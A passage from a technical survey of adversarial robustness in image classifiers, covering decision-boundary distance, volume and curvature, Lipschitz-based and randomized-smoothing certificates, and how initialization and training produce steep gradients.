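Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they kept getting closer under both kinds of training. This is probably because the loss penalizes mistakes, so training moves the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them. An image that has just become correctly classified is therefore right beside the boundary. This explains some of the decline in distance among correctly classified images, but Mickisch and colleagues saw these images get closer in general. Their summary of the experiments mentions CIFAR-10, but they present results only for the two simpler datasets.

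### Measuring the amount of boundary

In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko measure how much boundary a region contains instead of how near it is to an image. They rely on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For a smooth boundary and a small distance ε,

volume of the points within ε of the boundary ≈ 2ε × area of the boundary

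The approximation holds because a thin layer on both sides of a surface has a volume close to its thickness times the surface's area. Curvature adds terms in higher powers of ε.

To estimate the volume, they draw 100,000 random points from a region and apply a one-step attack of size ε to each. The share of points that change label estimates the share of the region within ε of the boundary. It is a lower estimate, because the attack can fail. They mainly used two regions:

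- **Around the training images.** Points lie within an l∞ distance of 0.2 of a training image, or 0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.
- **Between classes.** Bisection between two training images of different classes finds a point on the boundary, and the random points surround it at the same distances.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko then varied dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's units during training, and trained ten networks at each rate from 0 to 0.5. In convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes mostly rose with dropout. Fully connected networks followed no single pattern, and on Fashion-MNIST the best accuracy coincided with the largest volume between classes.

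The paper's abstract describes boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks. This is too strong, because it fits only the volume around the training images. For fully connected networks, the paper makes a looser claim, that the best accuracy coincides with a turning point in one of the two volumes. This is easy to satisfy when the curves are noisy and a turning point in either volume counts.

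The boundary can be close to the images even when the volume is small. In 3,072 dimensions, a random point within an l∞ distance of 0.05 of an image is typically about 1.6 away in l2 distance. The standard networks of Paiton and colleagues had a boundary within 0.25 of nearly every image. The volume therefore mostly reflects the parts of the boundary that random noise might reach, while an attacker uses points much closer to the image.

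### Flat or curved near the data

The curvature of a boundary at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. Paiton and colleagues count it as positive where the boundary wraps around the image like the inside of a bowl, and negative where it bends away. For a direction along the boundary,

curvature = −(second derivative of the score gap in that direction) / steepness

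Rescaling all scores changes neither the boundary nor this curvature. At the boundary point nearest the image, a positive curvature cannot exceed one divided by the distance between them. If the boundary curved more sharply toward the image, other points on it would be closer.

A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along it. Paiton and colleagues computed them by writing one coordinate of the boundary as a function of the others and taking that function's second derivatives. They replaced the networks' ReLU activations with ELU, a smoother function, because ReLU networks are piecewise linear and have no useful second derivatives. They measured the curvatures at ten boundary points for each of 50 images.

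Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary resembled a high-dimensional saddle. In standard networks, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative. The boundary curved more between an image and its adversarial examples than between two test images, and more along adversarial directions than along random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, particularly near the images.

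This largely agrees with earlier work. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies that found the boundary to be flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and flatter after adversarial training. Much of that evidence concerns the curvature of the loss, which changes when the scores are rescaled. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary itself and found a similar pattern.

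Some of the earlier formulas, however, don't measure the curvature of the boundary. According to Paiton and colleagues, a 2018 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left out the division by the steepness, so rescaling the scores would change the result. A 2019 paper by the same group used the second derivatives of the loss. Paiton and colleagues tested two other formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is one divided by the radius. The formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, as printed, omits a step that scales the gradient to length one. It was off by about 150,000 for a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, whose true curvature is 0.1. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the original calculations may still have been correct for the cases they covered.

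They also reject a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues, but its error is much less serious. In all nine tests, the average error equals the correct curvature divided by the number of dimensions. This is exactly what would happen if the formula returned every curvature correctly but also added one zero for the direction that leaves the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 network, that would change the average curvature by about 0.03%.

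The work on boundary volume assumes that the boundary is nearly flat. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko use this assumption to argue that an l∞ attack can replace an l2 one, because the ratio between the two distances to the boundary is almost the same for nearly all flat boundaries in high dimensions. They give the ratio of l2 to l∞ distance as about 0.8, but this is impossible because the l2 distance is never the shorter of the two. The correct value is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of dimensions, but the argument depends only on the ratio being nearly constant across boundaries.

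The paper's own MNIST results show some bending of the boundary. The volume around the training images grew faster than linearly with ε, as it would if the boundary were curved. A weakening attack could not explain this, because it would make the volume grow more slowly. The effect shrank as dropout increased and did not appear on the other datasets.

So the boundary is flat enough in most directions for linear approximations to work well over short distances, but it curves too much in a few directions for a single flat surface to describe it. Neither property determines how vulnerable a network is. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that how easily a classifier can be fooled depends on the distance from the input to the boundary, and that a curved boundary is not necessarily closer than a flat one.

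### Larger image models and language models

Recent studies of larger image models mostly measure distances in networks built to be robust. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run several minimum-norm attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and keep the shortest distance found for each image. They plot the share of images still classified correctly at every radius, because a ranking at one radius may not hold at another. When they varied the radius in AutoAttack, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the l∞ ranking, and 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five in the l2 ranking.

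Scionis and colleagues also looked for small combinations of attacks that nearly match the results of the whole pool. Their l2 combination used 4,000 passes through the network and did at least as well as AutoAttack, which needed up to 7,566, on 12 of 13 networks not used to choose the combination. Their measure of success compares each combination with the best result in the pool, so it cannot detect a nearer boundary point that every attack in the pool missed.

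*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) reports results for VGG16, an ordinary ImageNet network designed in 2014. Over 112 adversarial examples, the average change per pixel value was 0.0107 (as a root mean square). Szegedy and colleagues had found 0.0065 for AlexNet, but differences in the attack and the choice of images could account for the gap.

Little evidence exists on the shape of the boundary in large image models. Paiton and colleagues tested only MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and their curvature calculation takes a great deal of computation for bigger images. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its full table of second derivatives has more than 22 billion entries.

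There is even less evidence for language models, and it isn't obvious how to define distance between prompts. A pixel can change by any small amount, but a prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and no prompt lies halfway between two others that differ in one token. An evaluator could count changed tokens or measure distance between the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but most points between those vectors don't correspond to any text. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect the findings from images to carry over only where such a distance is meaningful.

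In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which two complete outputs tie as the most probable. They estimate that a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters has about 10^169,790 possible outputs, each with its own region of prompts. Comparing them all is impossible, so they sample a limited number of outputs and square the difference in log-probability between the two most probable ones. This squared difference is zero on the boundary and plays the same role as the score gap for an image classifier.

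A small value means that the model almost chose a different output. Whether a small change to the prompt would make it do so also depends on how quickly the difference changes from one prompt to the next. The definition treats each wording as a separate class, so a tie between two phrasings of the same answer counts as much as a tie between a correct answer and a wrong one. Liang and colleagues describe their work as the first to construct decision boundaries for language models. They write that earlier studies either reduced the problem to two classes or used "decision boundary" as a metaphor.

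## Proving a minimum distance with a limit on steepness

To certify a radius around an image, we have to prove that no change within that radius can alter the predicted class, even a change that no attack has tried. A limit on steepness makes this possible. If the gap between the top two class scores can shrink only slowly as the image changes, the image has to move some minimum distance before the gap reaches zero.

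### The certificate

Suppose that moving an image by an l2 distance r moves its whole list of scores by at most L × r, also in l2. Let g be the score gap. In the worst case the score of the predicted class falls by some amount a while the rival's score rises by b, and the limit requires a² + b² ≤ (Lr)². The sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, at Lr/√2 each, so the gap can fall by at most √2 × Lr. It stays above zero as long as r is smaller than g/(√2 × L), which gives

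certified radius = score gap / (√2 × L)

The other classes have lower scores than the runner-up, so none of them can exceed the predicted class's score within this radius either. In the l∞ norm, each score can change by the full Lr at once, so the divisor becomes 2L.

For the two-pixel classifier, L is 5.62, the largest factor by which its table of weights can stretch a change in the image. At (0.8, 0.4) the gap between the scores is 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8/(1.414 × 5.62) ≈ 0.10, while the boundary is 0.16 away. The certified radius is smaller than the true distance because the change that moves the scores most raises both of them together, which has little effect on the gap. Limiting the slope of the gap itself fixes this. That slope is 5 everywhere, so the certified radius becomes 0.8/5 = 0.16, exactly the distance to the boundary.

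The certificate resembles the first-order distance, which divides the score gap by its steepness at the image. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function with one output is the length of its largest gradient anywhere. Replacing the steepness at the image with this largest steepness turns the estimate into a proven minimum distance, which is usually much smaller. Multiplying all scores by ten still leaves the distance unchanged, since L grows tenfold too.

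### Why ordinary networks get no useful radius

Every feed-forward network built from standard layers, apart from attention layers, has some finite L. Multiplying the limits of the layers gives an upper bound on L with little computation. If one layer stretches changes by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the pair stretches them by at most 6. The limit for a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The limit for ReLU is 1.

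This product equals the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. If one layer doubles the first pixel and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the image is unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 but the product is over a million, so the certified radius is a million times too small.

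Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and obtained a product of 7,618.8. Their norm averages over input and output values, and the equivalent figure in l2 is about 435. Certifying even a radius of 0.14 would then require a score gap of about 87. A second network, trained with a limit on every layer, had a product of 15.2, or less than 1 in l2. It matched the first network's 45% accuracy on clean images and lost less accuracy as attacks grew larger.

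Computing L exactly would remove the slack, but is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. A ReLU network can have a different slope for each combination of active units. With 100 hidden units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and every known method has to search an enormous number of them in the worst case.

Even an exact constant would not give an ordinary network a large certified radius, because its boundary is close to the input. Brau and colleagues plot the score gap of a ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The gap is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. No valid certificate for that image can exceed that distance. The network they compare it with has an L of 1, and its certified radius for the same image is about 0.24.

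### Limits that hold only near the image

A global constant is set by the steepest point in the whole input space, which may be far from anything resembling a photograph. Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko showed in 2017 that a local limit is enough. If the slope of the gap is at most S everywhere within a distance R of the image, the label cannot change within a distance of g/S or R, whichever is smaller. The guaranteed radius cannot exceed R because the limit on the slope does not apply to points further out.

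Suppose the gap is 0.8 and its steepest slope is 50 across the input space, but at most 5 within 0.1 of the image and at most 6 within 0.2. The global limit gives a certified minimum distance of 0.8/50 = 0.016. The limit of 5 gives 0.8/5 = 0.16, but it only applies within 0.1 of the image, so the certified distance is 0.1. The limit of 6 gives 0.8/6 ≈ 0.13, more than eight times the global figure.

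One way to prove the local limit is to find which ReLU units stay off throughout the region. These units output zero, so they can be deleted from the weight matrices before multiplying the layer limits. This tightens the limit less as R grows, because fewer units are certain to stay off.

CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the local limit without proving it. It computes the gradient of the gap at many random points near the image and records the largest gradient length in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory to these maxima and uses its upper end as S. The method works on large networks and needs no special architecture.

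The result is an estimate of the distance, not a certificate. If the gap is nearly flat around the image and steep only in a thin layer, random points will probably miss that layer, and the fitted distribution won't reflect it. The estimate of S will then be too low, which makes the estimated distance too high. Ian Goodfellow raised this objection in 2018. A network that rounds pixel values before classifying an image has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so CLEVER would give it an enormous distance however near its boundary is. Obfuscated gradients, which make attacks fail, therefore make CLEVER unreliable too.

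The same problem affects training methods that enforce a limit by sampling. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) add Gaussian noise to training images and penalize the network wherever its output changes too fast between an image and its noisy copy. They prove that if a network stretches distances near an image by at most L, and a classifier on top of it tolerates changes of size ε in the network's output, then the whole system tolerates changes of size ε/L in the image. But sampling cannot establish that the limit holds at every point, so they call their results empirical. On MNIST, their best model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.20, while the models without the penalty had almost none.

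### Any boundary fits under a slope of 1

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a network with a small L is not limited to simple, smooth boundaries. Their main argument is that dividing any trained network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the constant 1. Like any rescaling, this leaves every label and every distance to the boundary unchanged.

Division alone leaves the certified radii as small as they were. Béthune and colleagues therefore also identify the function that makes them as large as possible for a given boundary. With two classes, the signed distance function assigns each image its distance to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Its slope never exceeds 1, which takes two steps to prove:

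- **Two images on the same side.** One way to get from the first image to the boundary is through the second. The first image's distance to the boundary is therefore at most the second's plus the distance between the images, so the two values differ by no more than that distance.
- **Two images on opposite sides.** The straight line between them crosses the boundary somewhere. Each image is at least as close to the boundary as it is to that crossing, so the two distances add up to at most the length of the line. That sum is the difference between the two values.

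The function's value at an image is by definition the image's distance to the boundary, so the certificate is exact. The gradient has length 1 almost everywhere and points directly away from or towards the boundary, so an attacker can reach the boundary in a single step. For the two-pixel classifier, the function is (3x₁ − 4x₂)/5. At (0.8, 0.4) it equals 0.16, and a step of that length against the gradient reaches (0.704, 0.528), the nearest boundary point.

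Béthune and colleagues extend the construction to more than two classes by setting the predicted class's score to the distance to the boundary and every other class's score to zero. The slope limit still holds, but the general certificate guarantees only 71% of the distance because of its factor of √2.

These results show that a suitable function exists, and a network still has to learn it. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with a limit of 1 to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged and almost fractal curve, and it did so closely. They also trained one on CIFAR-100, which has the format of CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. It reached 99.96% accuracy on these labels. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network had to draw a boundary around the images more or less individually. (The law of robustness, a theorem that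 ties low slope to network size, concerns networks that must match fixed target values, so it does not conflict with this.)

A cap on slope therefore limits the score gap at a given distance from the boundary, but not the shape of the boundary or the labels a classifier can assign. If the boundary is r away, the gap can be at most √2 × L × r. If a two-class network has an L of 1 and its boundary is 0.16 from an image, the gap at that image can be at most 0.23, which corresponds to a probability of 56%. With an L of 32, the same distance allows a probability of up to 99.9%.

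### What the loss does under a cap

This limit on confidence matters because the usual training loss falls as a network becomes more confident in correct answers. An ordinary network can keep reducing the loss on images it already classifies correctly by enlarging its scores, but a capped network has to move the boundary away from those images. Where images of different classes lie close together, moving the boundary away from some of them means misclassifying others.

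Béthune and colleagues control this trade-off with τ, a number that multiplies the scores before the loss converts them to probabilities. They call τ the temperature, but it has the opposite effect to the temperature T in defensive distillation, which divides the scores. Raising τ has the same effect on the loss as raising L. In one of their toy problems, each class has 90% of its points in a large cluster and 10% in a small one. The trained classifier ignored the small clusters as if they were noise when τ was low, and fitted them when τ was high.

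In the extreme case of τ close to zero, the loss for an image is approximately log 2 − τf/2, where f is the network's score, counted as negative if the predicted label is wrong. Minimizing the average loss is then nearly the same as maximizing the average f, so a large gain on one image can offset an error on another. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time, even on two classes that don't overlap. They attribute part of capped networks' poor reputation to the customary τ of 1. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small capped network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images.

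In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) varied L instead of τ, training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different caps. The last column of the table follows from the certificate and gives the score gap an image needs for a certified radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Cap L | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, l2 radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, l2 radius 0.14 | Gap needed |
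|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% | 0.8 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% | 6.4 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% | 25.6 |
| None | 93.0% | 0.3% | – | – |

The lowest cap doesn't give the highest certified accuracy, because that network gets too many clean images wrong. With the highest caps, certified accuracy collapses because widening the gap barely lowers the loss once the network is nearly certain, and a gap of 25.6 is far beyond that point. The network with a cap of 128 is still much harder to attack than the uncapped one. Its certified accuracy is close to zero at a radius of 0.14, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.8% at a radius more than three times as large, so its certificates are probably very loose.

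LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) chooses the cap automatically. After each pass through the training data, it uses held-out images to find the temperature at which the network's confidence best matches its accuracy, then divides L by that temperature. This tightens the cap if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The resulting network is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

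Although this network was well calibrated, its certified accuracy was only 34.5%, well below the 62.1% of the network with a cap of 4. Chiron and colleagues raised it to 63.1% by subtracting 3 from the correct class's score during training, which forces the network to produce wider gaps between scores, but clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 76.9%.

### Building a network with a known limit

Most designs give every layer a limit of 1, so the product for the whole network is also 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value achieves this, but it can greatly shrink vectors in other directions. After many layers, little of the difference between two images remains, and the score gaps are tiny. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so the product is no longer a loose bound on the network's steepness.

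Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the limit. Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty to the loss that pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality. The penalty competes with the rest of the loss, so the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal. Other methods train an unrestricted matrix and use a fixed formula to convert it into an orthogonal one every time the network runs. This makes the limit exact but adds computation to every layer.

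*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) enforces the limit during training by keeping its weight matrices orthogonal. An ordinary training step adds a small correction to the weights, which would destroy orthogonality, so LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation chosen to reduce the loss. Calculating the rotation exactly takes a lot of computation, but the steps are so small that the first few terms of a series are usually enough. At the end of each pass through the data, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated error.

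The nonlinear steps must not shrink differences either. ReLU shrinks them because it turns all negative values into zero. Common replacements sort values in pairs or, as in LipNeXt, take the absolute value of some of them. Convolutions, the sliding filters of ordinary image networks, can also shrink differences. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. Instead of using convolutions, they therefore shift some channels by one position and combine the results with the orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%.

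A known limit on steepness certifies only a small radius if the score gaps are small, so the loss has to reward wide gaps. To certify a radius ε, the gap must exceed √2 × L × ε, and a common method subtracts this amount from the correct class's score during training. GloRo, a method from 2021, adds an artificial class whose score is always the runner-up's plus √2 × L × ε. If the artificial class has the highest score, the network has failed to certify the image, and the ordinary loss penalizes this like any other mistake.

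### Transformers

Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies parts of the input by one another to decide how much weight each part gets, then applies those weights to the input. The larger the input values, the faster the output can change, with no upper limit.

Newhouse and colleagues modified attention to remove this problem and trained transformers with limits on all weight matrices. Their 145-million-parameter model, with a steepness bound below 10, correctly predicted 21.2% of the tokens in held-out internet text. An ordinary transformer of this kind reached 39.4%. A model with weight limits could match that only when its bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful for certification.

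That number reflects the bounding method much more than the model. The largest value inside the model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, so its calculations stayed very far from the worst case. But small internal values don't prove the model is insensitive to its input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For text, they point to a different kind of certificate, from 2025, which guarantees that a label won't change after a stated number of edits to the input.

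### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracies yet reported for networks with a built-in limit on steepness, all measured for l2 distance. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and was trained partly on images from a generative model. The ImageNet results come from two networks of 2 billion parameters, each trained for a different radius.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
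|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 36/255 moves each colour value by about two thirds of a brightness level. Even a radius of 108/255 only guarantees protection against l∞ changes of up to about two levels, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

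Clean accuracy drops even though Béthune and colleagues found that a cap doesn't restrict the labels, because these networks also need wide gaps around images they have never seen. Network size and the amount of data explain part of the drop. With the cap unchanged, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting on a small dataset, and after they added generated images, both accuracies rose with size. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so closing the remaining gap with data alone would take many doublings.

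Certified figures also depend on the program that computes them. The usual method for finding a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an L too small and a radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Tobler and colleagues that exploited flaws in GloRo's reference code. The code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 for a network that had adversarial examples within that radius. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so its guarantee also depends on the accuracy of its arithmetic.

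### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing limits slope without changing the network. It classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and takes a vote. If the winning class would get a share p of all possible votes and the runner-up a share q, the certified l2 radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The formula is another Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over the noise limits the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/σ, however steep the original network is.

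*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to l2 certification. Smoothing is ahead on ImageNet. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by using a ready-made generative model to remove the noise before classification. LipNeXt certified 41.2% at a much smaller radius, although Carlini's classifier had the advantage of pretraining on a larger set of photographs.

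A Lipschitz network certifies an image in a single pass, while smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes to estimate the vote. Hu and colleagues note that most studies of smoothing therefore test at most 1,000 images, and that each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually kept below 0.1%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

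## How initialization and training produce steep gradients

The score gap of an ordinary network is steep even before training, because the initial weights are random and an attacker can choose a perturbation that exploits all of them at once. Training removes some of this steepness but also creates new steepness. Most proofs about how this happens concern small networks and artificial data, so only experiments can show how far they apply to image classifiers.

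### Untrained networks

A two-class network needs only one output, the score gap, whose sign decides the label. In the simplest case, the output is linear, with d random weights of variance 1/d, the usual scale for a new layer. Suppose the input has length √d, so its values have a typical size of 1. The output is then a sum of d random terms that largely cancel, so its size is about 1. The gradient is the weight vector, whose length is also about 1, so the boundary is at a distance of about 1 from the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √d is about 55, so a change of roughly 2% of the input's length is enough to switch the label.

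Proofs for ReLU networks with random weights arrive at the same distance, the length of the input divided by √d, up to constants and logarithms. They hold for any fixed input other than zero, with high probability over the weights:

- **Shrinking layers.** Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the gradient stays long everywhere near the input, so an attacker who follows it in small steps must reach the boundary.
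- **Two layers of almost any width.** Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, allowed the hidden layer to be wider than the input and needed only one step.
- **Any fixed depth.** Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks whose layers can differ greatly in width.

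One step is enough because a wide random network is nearly linear around each input. With a smooth activation function, moving a distance of 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, so the first-order distance is accurate. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proves a similar result under weaker assumptions about the width and the activation function.

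Bubeck and colleagues also tested 10,000 combinations of random networks and random inputs at each size. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a single gradient step changed the sign of the network's output every time. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks had to be larger before every attack succeeded.

Extremely deep random networks are not sensitive to small changes in their input. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random network with at least d³ layers, where d is the number of input dimensions, has at least a 90% probability of being almost constant, so that it gives every input the same label. For a CIFAR-10 image, d³ is about 29 billion layers. They do not know how sensitivity changes between a handful of layers and that many.

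An untrained network's labels are arbitrary, so these proofs matter only if the short distances to the decision boundary persist after training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to distinguish even from odd digits in MNIST images scaled to a norm of 28. The theory for untrained networks predicts a distance of the order of 1, and for most of 1,000 images they found an adversarial example within a few units. But Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary moved abruptly away from the images in the first epoch and then came back, and random initial weights can't explain why it came back.

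### Larger images

Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that an l∞ change of size ε can move a linear score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs, which suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this by accounting for standard initialization, which scales the weights in proportion to 1/√n to stop the signal from growing or fading between layers. The score therefore moves by about ε√n. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same l∞ change moves the score of an untrained network about seven times as far.

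This agrees with the theorems on random networks, where the l2 distance to the boundary is about 1 regardless of the number of inputs. A change of length 1 spread evenly over n inputs changes each by only 1/√n.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the loss gradient grows in the same way in untrained ReLU networks when measured in the l1 norm, which determines the effect of an l∞ attack. The result covers fully connected and convolutional networks with almost any arrangement of layers, but not networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Average pooling makes the gradients smaller.

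To test whether training removes this dependence, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with similar structures and the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √n after training, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. The attacks changed each pixel value by only 0.08% of its range, or a fifth of a brightness level. Increasing the strength of adversarial training weakened the dependence and eventually removed it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

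At 256 pixels per side, each original pixel is copied so that it appears 64 times. A network could average the 64 copies and then do what the small network does, and an l∞ attack would gain nothing from the larger image. So the networks did not have to become more vulnerable on this data. Adversarial training apparently pushed them towards this kind of averaging.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that large gradients are the main cause of adversarial examples. Across CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the average loss gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of training method. But the loss gradient depends on the scale of the scores, so this correlation probably holds only among networks with scores of similar size. The results on enlarged images are better evidence, because the share of labels that an attack could change also rose.

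### Directions that the training data never use

Initial weights can survive training because the data give no reason to change them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a network with one hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights between the input and the hidden neurons. When such a network trains on an image, the update to each neuron is

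change in the neuron's weights = a number × the image

In gradient descent, each training image changes a first-layer neuron's weight vector by a multiple of that image. The multiple depends on the neuron and the error, and it is zero if the neuron is inactive. If every training image lies in some linear subspace of image space, every update therefore lies in that subspace too. The component of each weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value throughout training, because it does not affect the output for any training image and so does not affect the loss.

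An attacker can leave the subspace, and then those weights matter. Suppose that k of the m hidden neurons are active at an image and that ℓ of the d dimensions of the input space lie outside the data's subspace. Each active neuron contributes a random vector whose squared length is about (1/m) × (ℓ/d). These vectors are independent, so their squared lengths add up:

length of the gradient out of the subspace ≈ √(k/m × ℓ/d)

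With half the neurons active and 90% of the dimensions unused, the formula gives a length of 0.67. Melamed and colleagues proved that the true length is almost certainly at least 71% of the formula's value when ℓ is large.

A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates the mechanism. Its score gap is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has two training examples, (1, 0) labelled A and (−1, 0) labelled B. The weights start at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 3. Every update to w₂ is a multiple of x₂, which is zero in both examples, so w₂ stays at 3. Training raises w₁ to 3, where the classifier is 95% confident in the correct label for each example. The boundary is now the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which separates the examples but lies at 45° to the line through them. Its distance from (1, 0) is 0.71, but would be 1 if w₂ were zero.

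More unused inputs make the same effect much larger. The table extends the example to 100 of them, each starting with a weight of 3 or −3.

| Case | Score gap at the example | Steepness | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unused input | 3 | 4.2 | 0.71 |
| 100 unused inputs | 3 | 30.1 | 0.10 |
| 100 unused inputs, initial weights 100 times smaller | 3 | 3.0 | 0.995 |
| 100 unused inputs, training continues until w₁ = 6 | 6 | 30.6 | 0.20 |

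In a ReLU network, a large gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary, because neurons can switch on or off as the input moves, which changes the gradient. Melamed and colleagues constructed a direction that avoids this problem. It is the sum of the unused parts of all the weight vectors that lower the output, minus the sum of the unused parts of those that raise it. The same direction, with its sign chosen to oppose the label, works for every input in the subspace. The distance needed to cross the boundary is proportional to the network's output at that input.

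The third row of the table suggests that starting with smaller weights could help. Melamed and colleagues tried this on three-layer networks, using MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions and random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space. Dividing the first layer's initial weights by a constant moved the boundary further away for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data's subspace, but made almost no difference to attacks within that subspace. Small initial weights can also make the signal in a deep network fade until training fails, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note.

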